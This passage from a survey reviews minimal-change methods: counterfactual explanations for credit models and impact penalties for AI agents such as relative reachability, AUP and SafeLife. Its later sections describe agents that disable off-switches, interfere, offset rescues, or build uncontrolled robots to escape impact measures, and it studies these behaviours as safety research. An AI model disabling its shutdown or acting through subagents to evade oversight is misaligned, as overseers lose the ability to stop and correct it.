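Wachter and colleagues show how a poor choice of distance leads to absurd advice. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and with race restricted to its two valid values, the search proposed a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Grade averages span a much smaller numerical range than exam scores, so an impossible change in grades counted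 as a small one. They recommend dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. With this distance, the search changed only exam scores and race.

For the Black students in the sample, the explanation took the form "if your exam score were 33.5 and you were white". Nobody can follow that as advice, but it is evidence that the model's prediction depends on race. An explanation that doesn't change race isn't evidence that the prediction is independent of race, because it describes only one of the ways to change the prediction.

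### When the bank retrains its model

The bank may have a new model by the time the applicant has acted on its advice. If retraining raises the threshold in the loan example from 10 to 10.1, the bank will refuse the applicant at (9.2, 5.6). An applicant who went 2.5 units in the same direction, to (9.5, 6), would score 10.5 and be approved. One who moved 2.5 units by raising savings alone, to (8, 6.5), would score exactly 10 and be refused again. Moving further protects the applicant only if it raises the score far enough above the old threshold.

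Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, measured how often this happens. They generated counterfactuals for one neural network and then trained 50 more networks on the same data, changing only the random starting weights.

| Type of counterfactual | Home-equity credit: distance | Still valid (%) | German credit: distance | Still valid (%) | Fetal heart data: distance | Still valid (%) |
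|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.11 | 13.5 | 0.48 | 26.6 | 0.08 | 19.7 |
| Nearest, then made stable | 0.29 | 98.5 | 1.20 | 99.2 | 0.42 | 100 |
| ROAR (an earlier robust method) | 1.91 | 86.3 | 6.81 | 87.8 | 1.35 | 98.9 |
| Nearest real case | 0.56 | 51.1 | 2.50 | 95.3 | 0.15 | 70.5 |
| Nearest stable real case | 0.77 | 84.0 | 3.04 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |

*Distances are Euclidean, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1.*

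Between 73% and 87% of the nearest counterfactuals stopped working, even though the networks were trained on the same data. The stable versions nearly always kept working, but they were about 2.5 to 5 times as far from the original input. They were still closer than ROAR's counterfactuals on all three datasets and kept working more often, so greater distance doesn't guarantee robustness.

If retraining were equally likely to move the boundary towards an applicant or away, about half of the nearest counterfactuals should have survived. The figures were lower probably because the search picks the spot where this particular network's boundary comes unusually close to the applicant, and another network's boundary won't come as close there. When Hamman's team instead minimised the sum of absolute changes, which tends to alter fewer features, 39%, 59% and 75% of counterfactuals survived on the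 three datasets.

Dividing distance by the survival rate gives a rough estimate of the average distance travelled per approval, and it suggests that the nearest counterfactuals can require more change overall than the stable ones. On the home-equity data, the average is 0.81 for the nearest counterfactuals and 0.29 for the stable ones. On German credit it is 1.80 against 1.21, and on the heart data the two are about equal. This estimate somewhat overstates the effect of failure, because an applicant who is refused again keeps the progress already made.

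To make a counterfactual stable, Hamman and colleagues sample 1,000 random points around it and compute

$$\hat R(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(m(x_i) - |m(x)-m(x_i)|\Big),$$

where m is the model's score from 0 to 1, x is the counterfactual, and x₁ to x_k are the sampled points. They then move the counterfactual until this value passes a threshold. A point with a score of 0.6 whose neighbours score 0.9 and 0.3 gets a stability of only 0.3. If the neighbours score 0.65 and 0.55, it gets 0.55. A high score surrounded by erratic ones is probably an accident of training.

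### Going further in the same model

Models built from many decision trees have the same problem. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) removed a single record from the German credit data and retrained the model. About 27% of the nearest counterfactuals no longer produced the desired outcome.

For a harder test, they trained one model on each half of the home-equity data. They also tried the simplest remedy, asking for a higher score than approval requires.

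| Score required of the counterfactual | Distance | Still valid (%) | Outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (enough for approval) | 0.21 | 29.5 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 92.2 | 51 |
| 0.75 | 1.13 | 98.9 | 66 |
| 0.8 | 2.11 | 100 | 85 |
| 0.5, then moved towards stable real cases | 1.52 | 100 | 5 |

*Distance is the sum of absolute changes. The share of outliers, meaning points unlike the real applicants, follows from the average outlier score.*

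Shrinking the change towards the threshold makes the advice more likely to fail, which reverses the usual answer to the strength question. But going further takes more effort and produces points that are less and less like any real applicant. The method in the last row, which Dutta and colleagues call RobX, avoids this by choosing a better direction. It starts from an ordinary counterfactual and moves it towards real, approved cases in stable regions until it passes a stability test.

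Both teams prove that, for any counterfactual, some possible future model would reject it. Dutta and colleagues also point out that advice should change when economic conditions do, so they aim only for robustness to routine retraining.

*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) lets the user choose how robust a counterfactual should be. The method trains a sample of models with the kinds of change the user expects, such as new settings or slightly different data, and counts how many give the counterfactual the desired outcome. By the paper's formula, if all 20 models in a sample do, the user can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such models would. A stricter requirement usually means moving further from the original counterfactual. The guarantee depends on the user anticipating the right kinds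 of change.

All of these methods put the burden of the bank's retraining on the applicant, who is asked for more income or savings than the current model requires. The bank could instead keep a record of its advice and honour it. Dutta and colleagues object that this takes a lot of storage and could be unfair, since two nearly identical applicants might get different decisions if only one had received advice. The fairness objection seems weaker when the applicant who received the advice has spent a year following it.

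### Why it helps to resemble real people

Networks trained on the same data tend to agree where there are many examples, because they all have to fit those examples. Where examples are sparse, a network's decision boundary can fall almost anywhere without affecting accuracy. Hamman and colleagues trained networks on a simple two-dimensional dataset and found that their boundaries varied widely in the empty regions but hardly at all in the dense ones.

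Dutta and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose that retrained models give a point an average score of at least τ, with a standard deviation of at most V. If τ is above 0.5, the probability that a retrained model rejects the point is at most

$$\frac{V^2}{V^2 + (\tau-0.5)^2}.$$

With τ = 0.7, the limit is 20% when V = 0.1 and 69% when V = 0.3. The same margin therefore protects much better where models agree.

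A counterfactual copied from a real applicant can still fail, because that applicant may have only just been approved. In the home-equity test on tree-based models, counterfactuals that copied the nearest approved applicant survived only 35.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% and 29.5% for the nearest artificial points found with two methods, even though the copied applicants were four to five times further away. Real cases can also be atypical. In the heart data, about two-thirds of the stable real cases that Hamman's team selected were outliers.

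The nearest counterfactual can also be meaningless to a person. In image recognition, an adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people barely notice, yet the model labels it as something else. Finding the smallest such alteration is the same problem as finding the nearest counterfactual, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01, and the score has to rise by 2. The shortest change raises every pixel by 0.02. It has a length of 2, as in the loan example, but a person learns nothing from it about what the model detects.

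Wachter and colleagues suggest that such images lie just outside the space of real ones, and conclude that a counterfactual should come from a world that is possible as well as close. Their preferred distance measure helps by concentrating the change in a few features. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) recommend directly requiring the counterfactual to lie where the data are dense, a property researchers call plausibility.

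They are concerned with fairness between similar applicants. If two people with almost the same finances are refused, one may hear that a small rise in income would be enough while the other hears that several things have to change. They prove that if two such inputs are within ε of each other and the first is at distance D from its nearest counterfactual, their nearest counterfactuals can be at most 2ε + 2D apart. With ε = 0.1 and D = 2, the counterfactuals could be up to 4.2 apart.

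Closeness helps here because a smaller D gives a tighter limit. If the boundary is straight, as in the loan example, the nearest points under Euclidean distance are never further apart than the applicants themselves. Large jumps require a curved or broken boundary, or a distance that makes the search switch from one feature to another. But Artelt and colleagues report evidence that plausible counterfactuals are more stable than the nearest ones. A company could also create large jumps on purpose. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) describes a training method that leads the search to give very different advice to almost identical people, which could hide discrimination between groups.

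### Changing one thing changes others

Even if the model stays the same, the nearest approved point can be bad advice because the search for it treats every feature as separate. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of someone with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank. The model approves a loan if the salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. This person falls $25,000 short, so a counterfactual explanation might suggest raising the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000.

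But suppose people like this save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to the balance, which affects the model's score as much as another $15,000 of salary, and the loan is approved. The raise given in the explanation was two and a half times as large as necessary. With the smaller raise, salary rises by 13% and savings by 12%. A method that adds up percentage changes would rank this outcome behind a 20% rise in savings alone, even though the applicant has to change only their salary.

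Ignoring side effects of this kind can also produce advice that never works. In the first loan example, the applicant needs 3.33 more units of income if nothing else changes. Suppose the better-paid job is in an expensive city, so each extra unit of income reduces savings by 0.75. Each unit then adds 0.6 to the score through income and removes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 through savings, so no raise is enough. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a rice farm that moves uphill because a model predicts a better yield there. The air is about 1°C cooler for every 100 metres of altitude, and the predicted yield may not improve once the model is given the lower temperature.

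They prove that changing only the features named in the explanation is sure, in general, to lead to the promised point only if none of those features affects any other. They therefore replace the search for the nearest point with a search for the cheapest set of actions A:

$$\arg\min_{A}\;\text{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad h(x^{A})\neq h(x),$$

where h is the model's decision and x^A is the applicant's situation after the actions and all their consequences. This is still a principle of minimal change, but it minimises effort instead of distance. The difference bears on the second premise, that measured size tracks real change, since two features that move together can add a lot of distance for a single action.

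The method needs equations for how each feature affects the others, which nobody has for most real applicants. Wachter and colleagues left causes out partly for this reason. They also wanted to help people check their records for mistakes. If the bank has recorded the wrong income, correcting it does not change the savings figure, so treating the features as separate is reasonable in that case.

### Passing the test without serving the purpose

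A person can also follow the advice and get the decision they wanted without improving the outcome the model was meant to predict. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives an example from car insurance. Defensive drivers tend to buy minivans, so a model learns to charge minivan owners less. The smallest change that lowers someone's premium may then be to buy a minivan, which wouldn't make them drive more safely.

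Such advice becomes less reliable once enough people follow it. Suppose 5% of 1,000 minivan owners make a claim each year, compared with 10% of other drivers. If 1,000 of the other drivers buy minivans and drive as before, the rate among minivan owners rises to 7.5%. A retrained model will offer minivan owners a smaller discount, and some may lose the lower premium they were promised. Adding a margin against random retraining would not prevent this, because the advice itself causes the change.

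König and colleagues propose recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the real outcome. If nobody knows exactly how the outcome arises, a fallback is to recommend changes only to its causes. Both versions depend on strong assumptions, including that the features predict the outcome perfectly and that someone knows the causal structure. They also can't help when the supply of what people want is limited. If every applicant to a university with 100 places improves, the standard for admission rises.

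This is the clearest failure of the fourth premise in this field, because the explanation only has to describe a change that would alter the model's decision. But the minivan explanation is the right one for someone auditing the model, since it shows what the model relies on. König and colleagues suggest offering both kinds on request and guaranteeing results only for recommendations that improve the real outcome.

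### What people learn from the nearest change

The best evidence for small changes comes from an experiment on how people learn. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), people played an online game in which they fed plants to a pack of aliens. The pack grew or shrank depending on the combination of plants. Only three of the five plants mattered. More of plant 2 helped, but only alongside the right amount of plant 4 or plant 5. After every second round, the players saw what they could have fed the aliens for a better result.

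One group saw the nearest better combination, while the other saw the nearest better combination that appeared in the model's training data, which the team counted as plausible. After the team excluded inattentive players, 40 remained in the first group and 34 in the second. The first group ended with larger packs, by 0.7 standard deviations in round 11 and 1.1 in round 12, the last. The team had expected the plausible examples to teach more.

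Averaged over the whole game, the groups did not differ reliably. Each round multiplied the previous pack, so a modest advantage in choosing plants could grow into a large one by the end. The players with the nearest examples were no faster and didn't find the explanations more useful. When asked which of the five plants were relevant, they got 2.9 right on average, compared with 3.2 in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. They may have learned to make better choices without being able to say why.

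Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a near miss is easier to compare with one's own attempt, and may be more motivating. The experiment's design supports this explanation. The full data contained every possible combination of plants, and the team trained the model on only a sample so that the two kinds of explanation would differ. Combinations missing from the sample were therefore no less realistic than those in it. The experiment compared nearer examples with further ones, and provides little evidence on whether real plausibility helps, especially for people who know the subject and would notice an absurd suggestion.

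The model also stayed the same throughout the game, and players could choose any amount of each plant without affecting the others. The nearest counterfactual is least likely to fail as advice under these conditions. A loan applicant who wants to understand a refusal may well learn most from the nearest approved case but still need to make a larger change to get the loan.

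## Agents penalised for their impact on the world

Unlike a counterfactual explanation, which has no effect until somebody acts on it, a robot or software agent acts directly and can break things that its reward function doesn't cover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests giving such an agent a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good, which would make it avoid large effects. It also points out that the baseline from which to count changes is hard to define.

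### An AI that leaves the world as if it were off

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving a powerful AI the objective

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where u rewards success at a task such as making paperclips, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters. They put a ceiling on u but not on R, so that no amount of success can make up for an enormous impact. The hope is that the AI makes a few more paperclips and otherwise leaves the world alone.

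Their baseline is a world in which nobody switched the AI on. To give that world a probability, they would send the starting signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The AI's impact is the difference between its predictions for the world given that the signal arrives (X) and given that it fails (¬X).

At the level of atoms, every action changes everything, so they describe the world with millions or billions of varied facts instead. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Writing V for the full list of values, one version of the penalty is

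$$R = \max_v \big|P(V=v\,|\,X) - P(V=v\,|\,\neg X)\big|.$$

The AI only has to predict these facts, so nobody has to measure them. Consequences it cannot predict therefore do not count as impact. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then happens to swing a close election, its predictions hardly differ between X and ¬X. KL divergence would not work on the uncoarsened worlds, because X has probability 1 in one case and 0 in the other, which makes the divergence infinite.

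This formula can give a small value for a large change if the change is spread over many outcomes. Suppose that without the AI there are a million equally likely outcomes, and that the AI replaces them with a million different ones, also equally likely. No outcome's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so R is 0.000001, while the total variation distance would be 1, its maximum. The formula works better if the AI steers the future towards a few outcomes, as Armstrong and Levinstein expect a powerful AI to do.

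An AI with no impact is also useless. A developer could start with a very high penalty weight μ and lower it until the AI does something. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the developer might lower μ a million times without effect, and that the next step might then make the AI dangerous without it ever having been useful. For some tasks there may be no safe setting, because the news alone that the AI had acted could change economic policy or the future of AI.

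Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to get a large, chosen effect from AIs that each have a small impact. Two AIs have to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each counts its impact only in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so supplying the right coordinate has little impact. When both AIs are on, the laser hits. Many agents that each have a small impact could also have a large combined impact by accident. They suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another, but call this a patch for one problem.

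### Two choices: a baseline and a measure of deviation

Krakovna and colleagues turned the idea into something a reinforcement learning agent can compute. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}),$$

where r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A KL penalty towards a trusted policy usually compares choices of action, whereas this compares states of the world.

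They consider three baselines:

- the **starting state**, in which the agent began
- **inaction**, the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start
- **stepwise inaction**, the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

The simplest deviation measure is unreachability, which asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Define the reachability of state y from state x as

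$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N(x;y)}\big],$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is at most 1. If γ = 1, R is the probability of ever reaching y. Unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′). Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline, and averages the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y\in S}\max\big(R(s';y)-R(s;y),\,0\big).$$

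Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. Their method, AUP, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most that the agent could earn from auxiliary reward i if it took action a now, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

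The designers may have written the wrong reward and want to correct it later. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if that goal is not among them. In one of the team's tests, five random reward functions were enough.

### An egg and a vase

A five-square room shows how the measures differ. The agent starts at S and has to reach the goal, G. The only way out of S is through E, where the agent will crush an egg. From E it can reach G through V, where it would break a vase, or through F, which is empty.

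While the egg is whole, the agent can only be at S, which gives one state. With the egg crushed and the vase whole, it can be at S, E, F or G, which gives four. With both broken, it can be on any of the five squares. That makes ten states, and all ten are reachable at the start. Nothing else in the room moves, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. With γ = 1, the penalties at the goal are:

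| Route | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through F, egg crushed | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Through V, egg and vase broken | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose that β = 1 and that the floor at F is slow to cross, which reduces the agent's reward by 0.2. The agent breaks the vase under unreachability, because the penalty is the same either way. It goes through F under relative reachability, because it loses 0.2 of reward but avoids 0.4 of penalty.

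AUP can be given three auxiliary goals here: having a whole egg, having a whole vase and standing on V. Each scores 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if not. At E the egg is gone, so doing nothing leaves two achievable goals. Stepping onto V leaves one, a loss of one out of two. With λ = 0.67, the strength Turner and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.33. Stepping onto F incurs no penalty, so the agent again spares the vase.

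### Three bad incentives

A penalty can also lead an agent to cause trouble it would never have caused without one. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this in three small gridworlds, two of them new, and also tested whether penalties fail to reflect the size of the damage.

In the first, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to take the sushi off the belt. The team calls this interference. With the starting state as the baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the sushi. With either inaction baseline, the agent left it alone, because the person would have eaten it even if the agent had done nothing.

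The next gridworld has a vase on the belt instead of sushi, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing the vase before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline counts an intact vase as a deviation for the rest of the 20-step episode. If the penalty is one point a step, the agent scores highest by collecting its 50 points and then putting the vase back on the belt. This behaviour, called offsetting, undoes the rescue that the designers wanted. Stepwise inaction removes the incentive because it penalises the rescue only once, when it happens.

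The remaining gridworld, from an earlier set of safety tests, has a box in the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never move it again. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, so unreachability is at its maximum for both, just as it would be whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. The agent took the short route under all three baselines.

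| | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | fails on the box | fails on the box, and on the vase if γ < 1 | fails on the box |
| Relative reachability | fails on the sushi | fails on the vase, unless γ = 1 and only losses count | passes all three |
| Attainable utility | fails on the sushi | usually fails on the vase | passes all three |

Relative reachability is an exception because the agent can easily put a rescued vase back, so with γ = 1 no state has become unreachable and there is no penalty to offset. For every combination, the team chose the β that did best on a hidden score for good behaviour. A developer without such a score would have to guess the value of β, as with the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tested.

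These results are relevant to the second and third premises, that measured size reflects how much has changed and that larger changes tend to do more harm. In the box test, the unreachability measure assigns the same size to two very different outcomes. In the vase test, the agent does harm to reduce its measured impact.

### Penalising gains as well as losses

Relative reachability penalises only lost options, while AUP also penalises new ones. People rarely mind if an agent becomes better at what they want, but Turner and colleagues included gains because a penalty on losses alone does not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can pursue no goals afterwards, so disabling the switch gives it more options than doing nothing would.

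The experiments tested seven agents in five gridworlds, each with a different harmful behaviour to avoid: pushing a box into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
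| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, without a model for looking ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, losses only) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

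The agent with no penalty passed the vase and pallet tests, so the attempt to limit impact caused the failures on those two tests. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains as AUP does.

However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than penalising losses does. An agent that cures a disease or builds a bridge creates options, and AUP would count those as impact to the extent that they help the agent with its auxiliary goals.

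### Delayed effects and the open door

Stepwise inaction misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By then it will break whatever the agent does, so a broken vase counts as the default and the agent is not penalised.

In the off-switch test, AUP can understate the effect of disabling the switch because it compares that action with doing nothing for only one step. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is one point for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. If the agent disables the switch now, it can attain 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next and attain 0.996 × 250 = 249 points. AUP's penalty before scaling is therefore 1, whereas comparing disabling the switch with being shut down would give a difference of 250. This is why AUP failed the test when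 it had no model for looking ahead.

The remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent uses a model of its environment to predict what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing for several steps. It compares this with what the model predicts would happen if it did nothing throughout. The drop then incurs a penalty as soon as the agent lets go, provided the rollout is long enough and the model is accurate.

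Rollouts still don't give the agent a reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If a broken vase counts as one unit of impact, the agent receives a penalty of one unit when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that the door will stay open. After that, leaving the door open adds no penalty, since the vase breaks by default, and closing it doesn't cancel the first penalty. Under AUP, the agent would even be penalised another unit for saving the vase, because doing so changes what would otherwise have happened.

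The plain inaction baseline compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never left the house. Leaving the door open incurs a penalty of one unit and closing it incurs none, so the agent closes it. But the same baseline led the other agent to put the vase it had rescued back on the belt. Both actions are forms of offsetting, and only the purpose of the task distinguishes them.

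Krakovna and colleagues recommend the plain inaction baseline and leave that distinction to the task reward. If the agent earns reward for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue, it has no reason to put the vase back. Leaving this to the reward seems reasonable, because designers usually know what they want better than what they don't want. But the penalty is then safe only if the reward is carefully written.

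### Keeping future tasks possible

The same work derives the penalty from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete an unknown future task, drawn at random from all possible goal states. Breaking a vase reduces this reward because the agent can no longer complete tasks that need the vase intact.

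On its own, this extra reward also encourages interference. Suppose a person will eat a dish of food at the next step unless the agent intervenes, and the future goal is equally likely to be that the food is eaten or uneaten. With γ = 0.9 and the extra reward at full weight, letting the person eat is worth 0.45 from the next step onwards, while guarding the food forever is worth 0.855 because it keeps both goals achievable.

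The team therefore runs an imaginary second agent that follows the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. In a deterministic environment, if the real agent could reach a goal in n steps and the imaginary one in n′, the goal is worth the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. Food that the person would have eaten by default then adds no reward, so guarding it is worth 0.405, less than the 0.45 for leaving it alone. The team proves that in such an environment no policy can earn more of this extra reward than the baseline policy does. The method then creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

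Chance makes the baseline harder to define. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should let it happen that time and should not break the vase the other nine times. An average over all ten doesn't capture this. The agent would have to know what the visitor will do each time, and the team sees no clear way to give it that knowledge outside a simulation.

In the gridworld tests, an exact calculation avoided both interference and side effects but ran out of memory in the largest gridworld, where an agent had to collect three coins without jamming three boxes against the walls. A neural network that estimated the future tasks averaged 1.04 jammed boxes there, compared with 3 without the extra reward. An agent that earned reward only for being able to return to its starting state also jammed all three boxes. Collecting a coin already made that return impossible, so jamming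 the boxes lost it no further reward. In the sushi test, the neural network version interfered in 5% of episodes with the baseline and 64% without it.

### SafeLife

Gridworlds with one vase or a few boxes are a poor guide to environments where damage can spread. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Green patterns nearby fall apart easily, and the agent's reward doesn't depend on them. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

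The side-effect score compares where cells of each colour tend to be in two copies of the world, one in which the agent acted and one in which it never did. Both copies run on for 1,000 steps after the agent finishes. During training, the agent instead received a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value, except the agent's own cell and its goals.

| Pattern removal | Penalty per cell | Task completed | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
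|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without spawners | 0 | 76 | 27 | – |
| | 1.0 | 70 | 19 | – |
| | 2.0 | 53 | 10 | – |
| With spawners | 0 | 76 | 28 | 9 |
| | 0.5 | 70 | 23 | 91 |
| | 1.0 | 29 | 10 | 87 |
| | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

*Percentages of the maximum possible. Yellow damage of about 10 is what random variation alone produces.*

In the levels without spawners, a stronger penalty reduced damage but also reduced the work done. With spawners, even the mildest penalty led the agent to destroy nearly all the yellow patterns, because each new cell was a change from the starting state and the agent did best by removing it. This is the sushi problem on a larger scale. The same penalty reduced damage to green cells from 28% to 23%, so a developer who looked only at those cells would have thought it a modest success.

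With a penalty of 1.5, the agent did no damage, but it also did none of its work. In levels where it only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The tasks have billions of possible states, and the agent couldn't learn many random reward functions, so they used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which served as that reward. The table compares AUP with PPO, which is the same training method without a penalty, and with PPO plus a penalty on changed cells.

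| Task | AUP's side effects (PPO = 100) | AUP's reward compared with PPO | Penalty on changed cells, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating patterns, easy | 28 | higher | also little damage, less reward |
| Removing patterns, easy | about 75 | similar | much less damage, less reward |
| Creating patterns, more green cells | 63 | lower | less damage, less reward |
| Creating patterns, with spawners | 39 | 11% higher | usually no reward at all |

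AUP reduced side effects on every task and improved the agent's performance on two of them, which is unusual for a safety penalty. The team suspects that the penalty happened to guide learning, since it can hardly improve an agent that is already optimal. In the three tasks without spawners, the penalty on changed cells had an advantage because it closely matches how SafeLife scores damage. Agents trained with that penalty also earned less reward than AUP agents in all three, so the two methods' side effects aren't compared at equal task performance.

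AUP penalises reversible changes lightly. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in at most k steps either way, the highest discounted total it can earn from any reward between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.97, moving a crate that the agent can put back in two steps changes any such total by at most 1.97, out of a possible 33.3. This bound doesn't apply to a crate wedged in a corner, because the agent can't move it back. A penalty that counts changed cells would treat both crates the same.

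More auxiliary rewards had helped in the earlier gridworlds, but in SafeLife one worked better than four or eight, and the team could not explain why. Replacing the learned number with a random function of the image worked well with spawners but achieved little elsewhere. When the team tested agents on the levels they had trained on, side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels, though they stayed below PPO's. A large enough penalty made the agent stop moving, as in the other experiments.

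### When doing nothing is dangerous

An inaction baseline treats doing nothing as harmless. Wainwright and Eckersley give the example of an agent driving a car. If the agent compares each action with doing nothing for a moment, it may conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive choice.

For example, suppose the car is on a bend and the agent has ten equally valuable auxiliary goals. Steering keeps all ten attainable, while a crash would leave only one. Under AUP's formula, the penalty for steering is 0.67 × (10 − 1)/1, or about 6, and letting go has no penalty. If arriving safely is worth 1 point, the agent lets go. A different scaling would shrink the penalty, but it would still be larger for steering than for letting go.

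A measure that counts only losses doesn't discourage steering, but it can leave avoidable damage unpenalised. Krakovna and colleagues note that if the default at every bend is a crash, the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would have spilled it too. They suggest a baseline such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one without reference to the task. A baseline in which the car never set off would count the crash as an impact. But it would also bring back offsetting, since the agent might deliver its passenger and then drive them home again to cancel the impact.

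In their work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues say that the inaction baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe. Bad outcomes that would occur anyway are not the agent's doing, so they don't count as its side effects. This defence of the baseline works for an agent that enters a situation already running without it. It works much less well once people depend on the agent, because stopping is then an action that affects them, as when a driver, a nurse or a power-grid controller causes harm by walking away in the middle of a shift.

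For a model edit, the first premise is that the original model is acceptable. The equivalent premise for an agent is that the world would be acceptable if the agent didn't take its next action. This is less likely to be true the longer the agent has been in charge of something.

### Subagents, world models and what people care about

Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023) reviews these proposals and several objections, including one they credit to Armstrong about agents that act through others. AUP and relative reachability both measure what the agent itself can do. Suppose an agent can attain 10 of 100 goals, and it builds a robot it doesn't control. The robot gains control of factories and can now attain 90 goals, all in the service of the agent's original task. The agent can still attain only 10, so AUP registers no change.

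This works only if the agent isn't penalised for building the robot and the robot is independent, since anything the agent could order it to do would count among the agent's own options. Naiff and Goel report that these conditions are loose. The agent might not need a robot if it could persuade a person to act for it. With a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, whatever the robot does later would also be part of the default, because it would happen even if the agent did nothing.

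The objection is more serious for AUP, which is supposed to stop agents from gaining power, than for relative reachability, which is meant to stop them from losing options. A robot doesn't restore options that the agent has lost. Even so, a sufficiently powerful agent could make drastic changes while keeping every state within its reach. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty is based on a long list of facts about the world rather than the agent, so it is the same whoever causes a change.

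Choosing the facts for that list is a different problem. Naiff and Goel retell another of Armstrong's examples, in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Any useful measure has to give more weight to what people care about, and this weakens the hope that "change little" would be much simpler to specify than human values.

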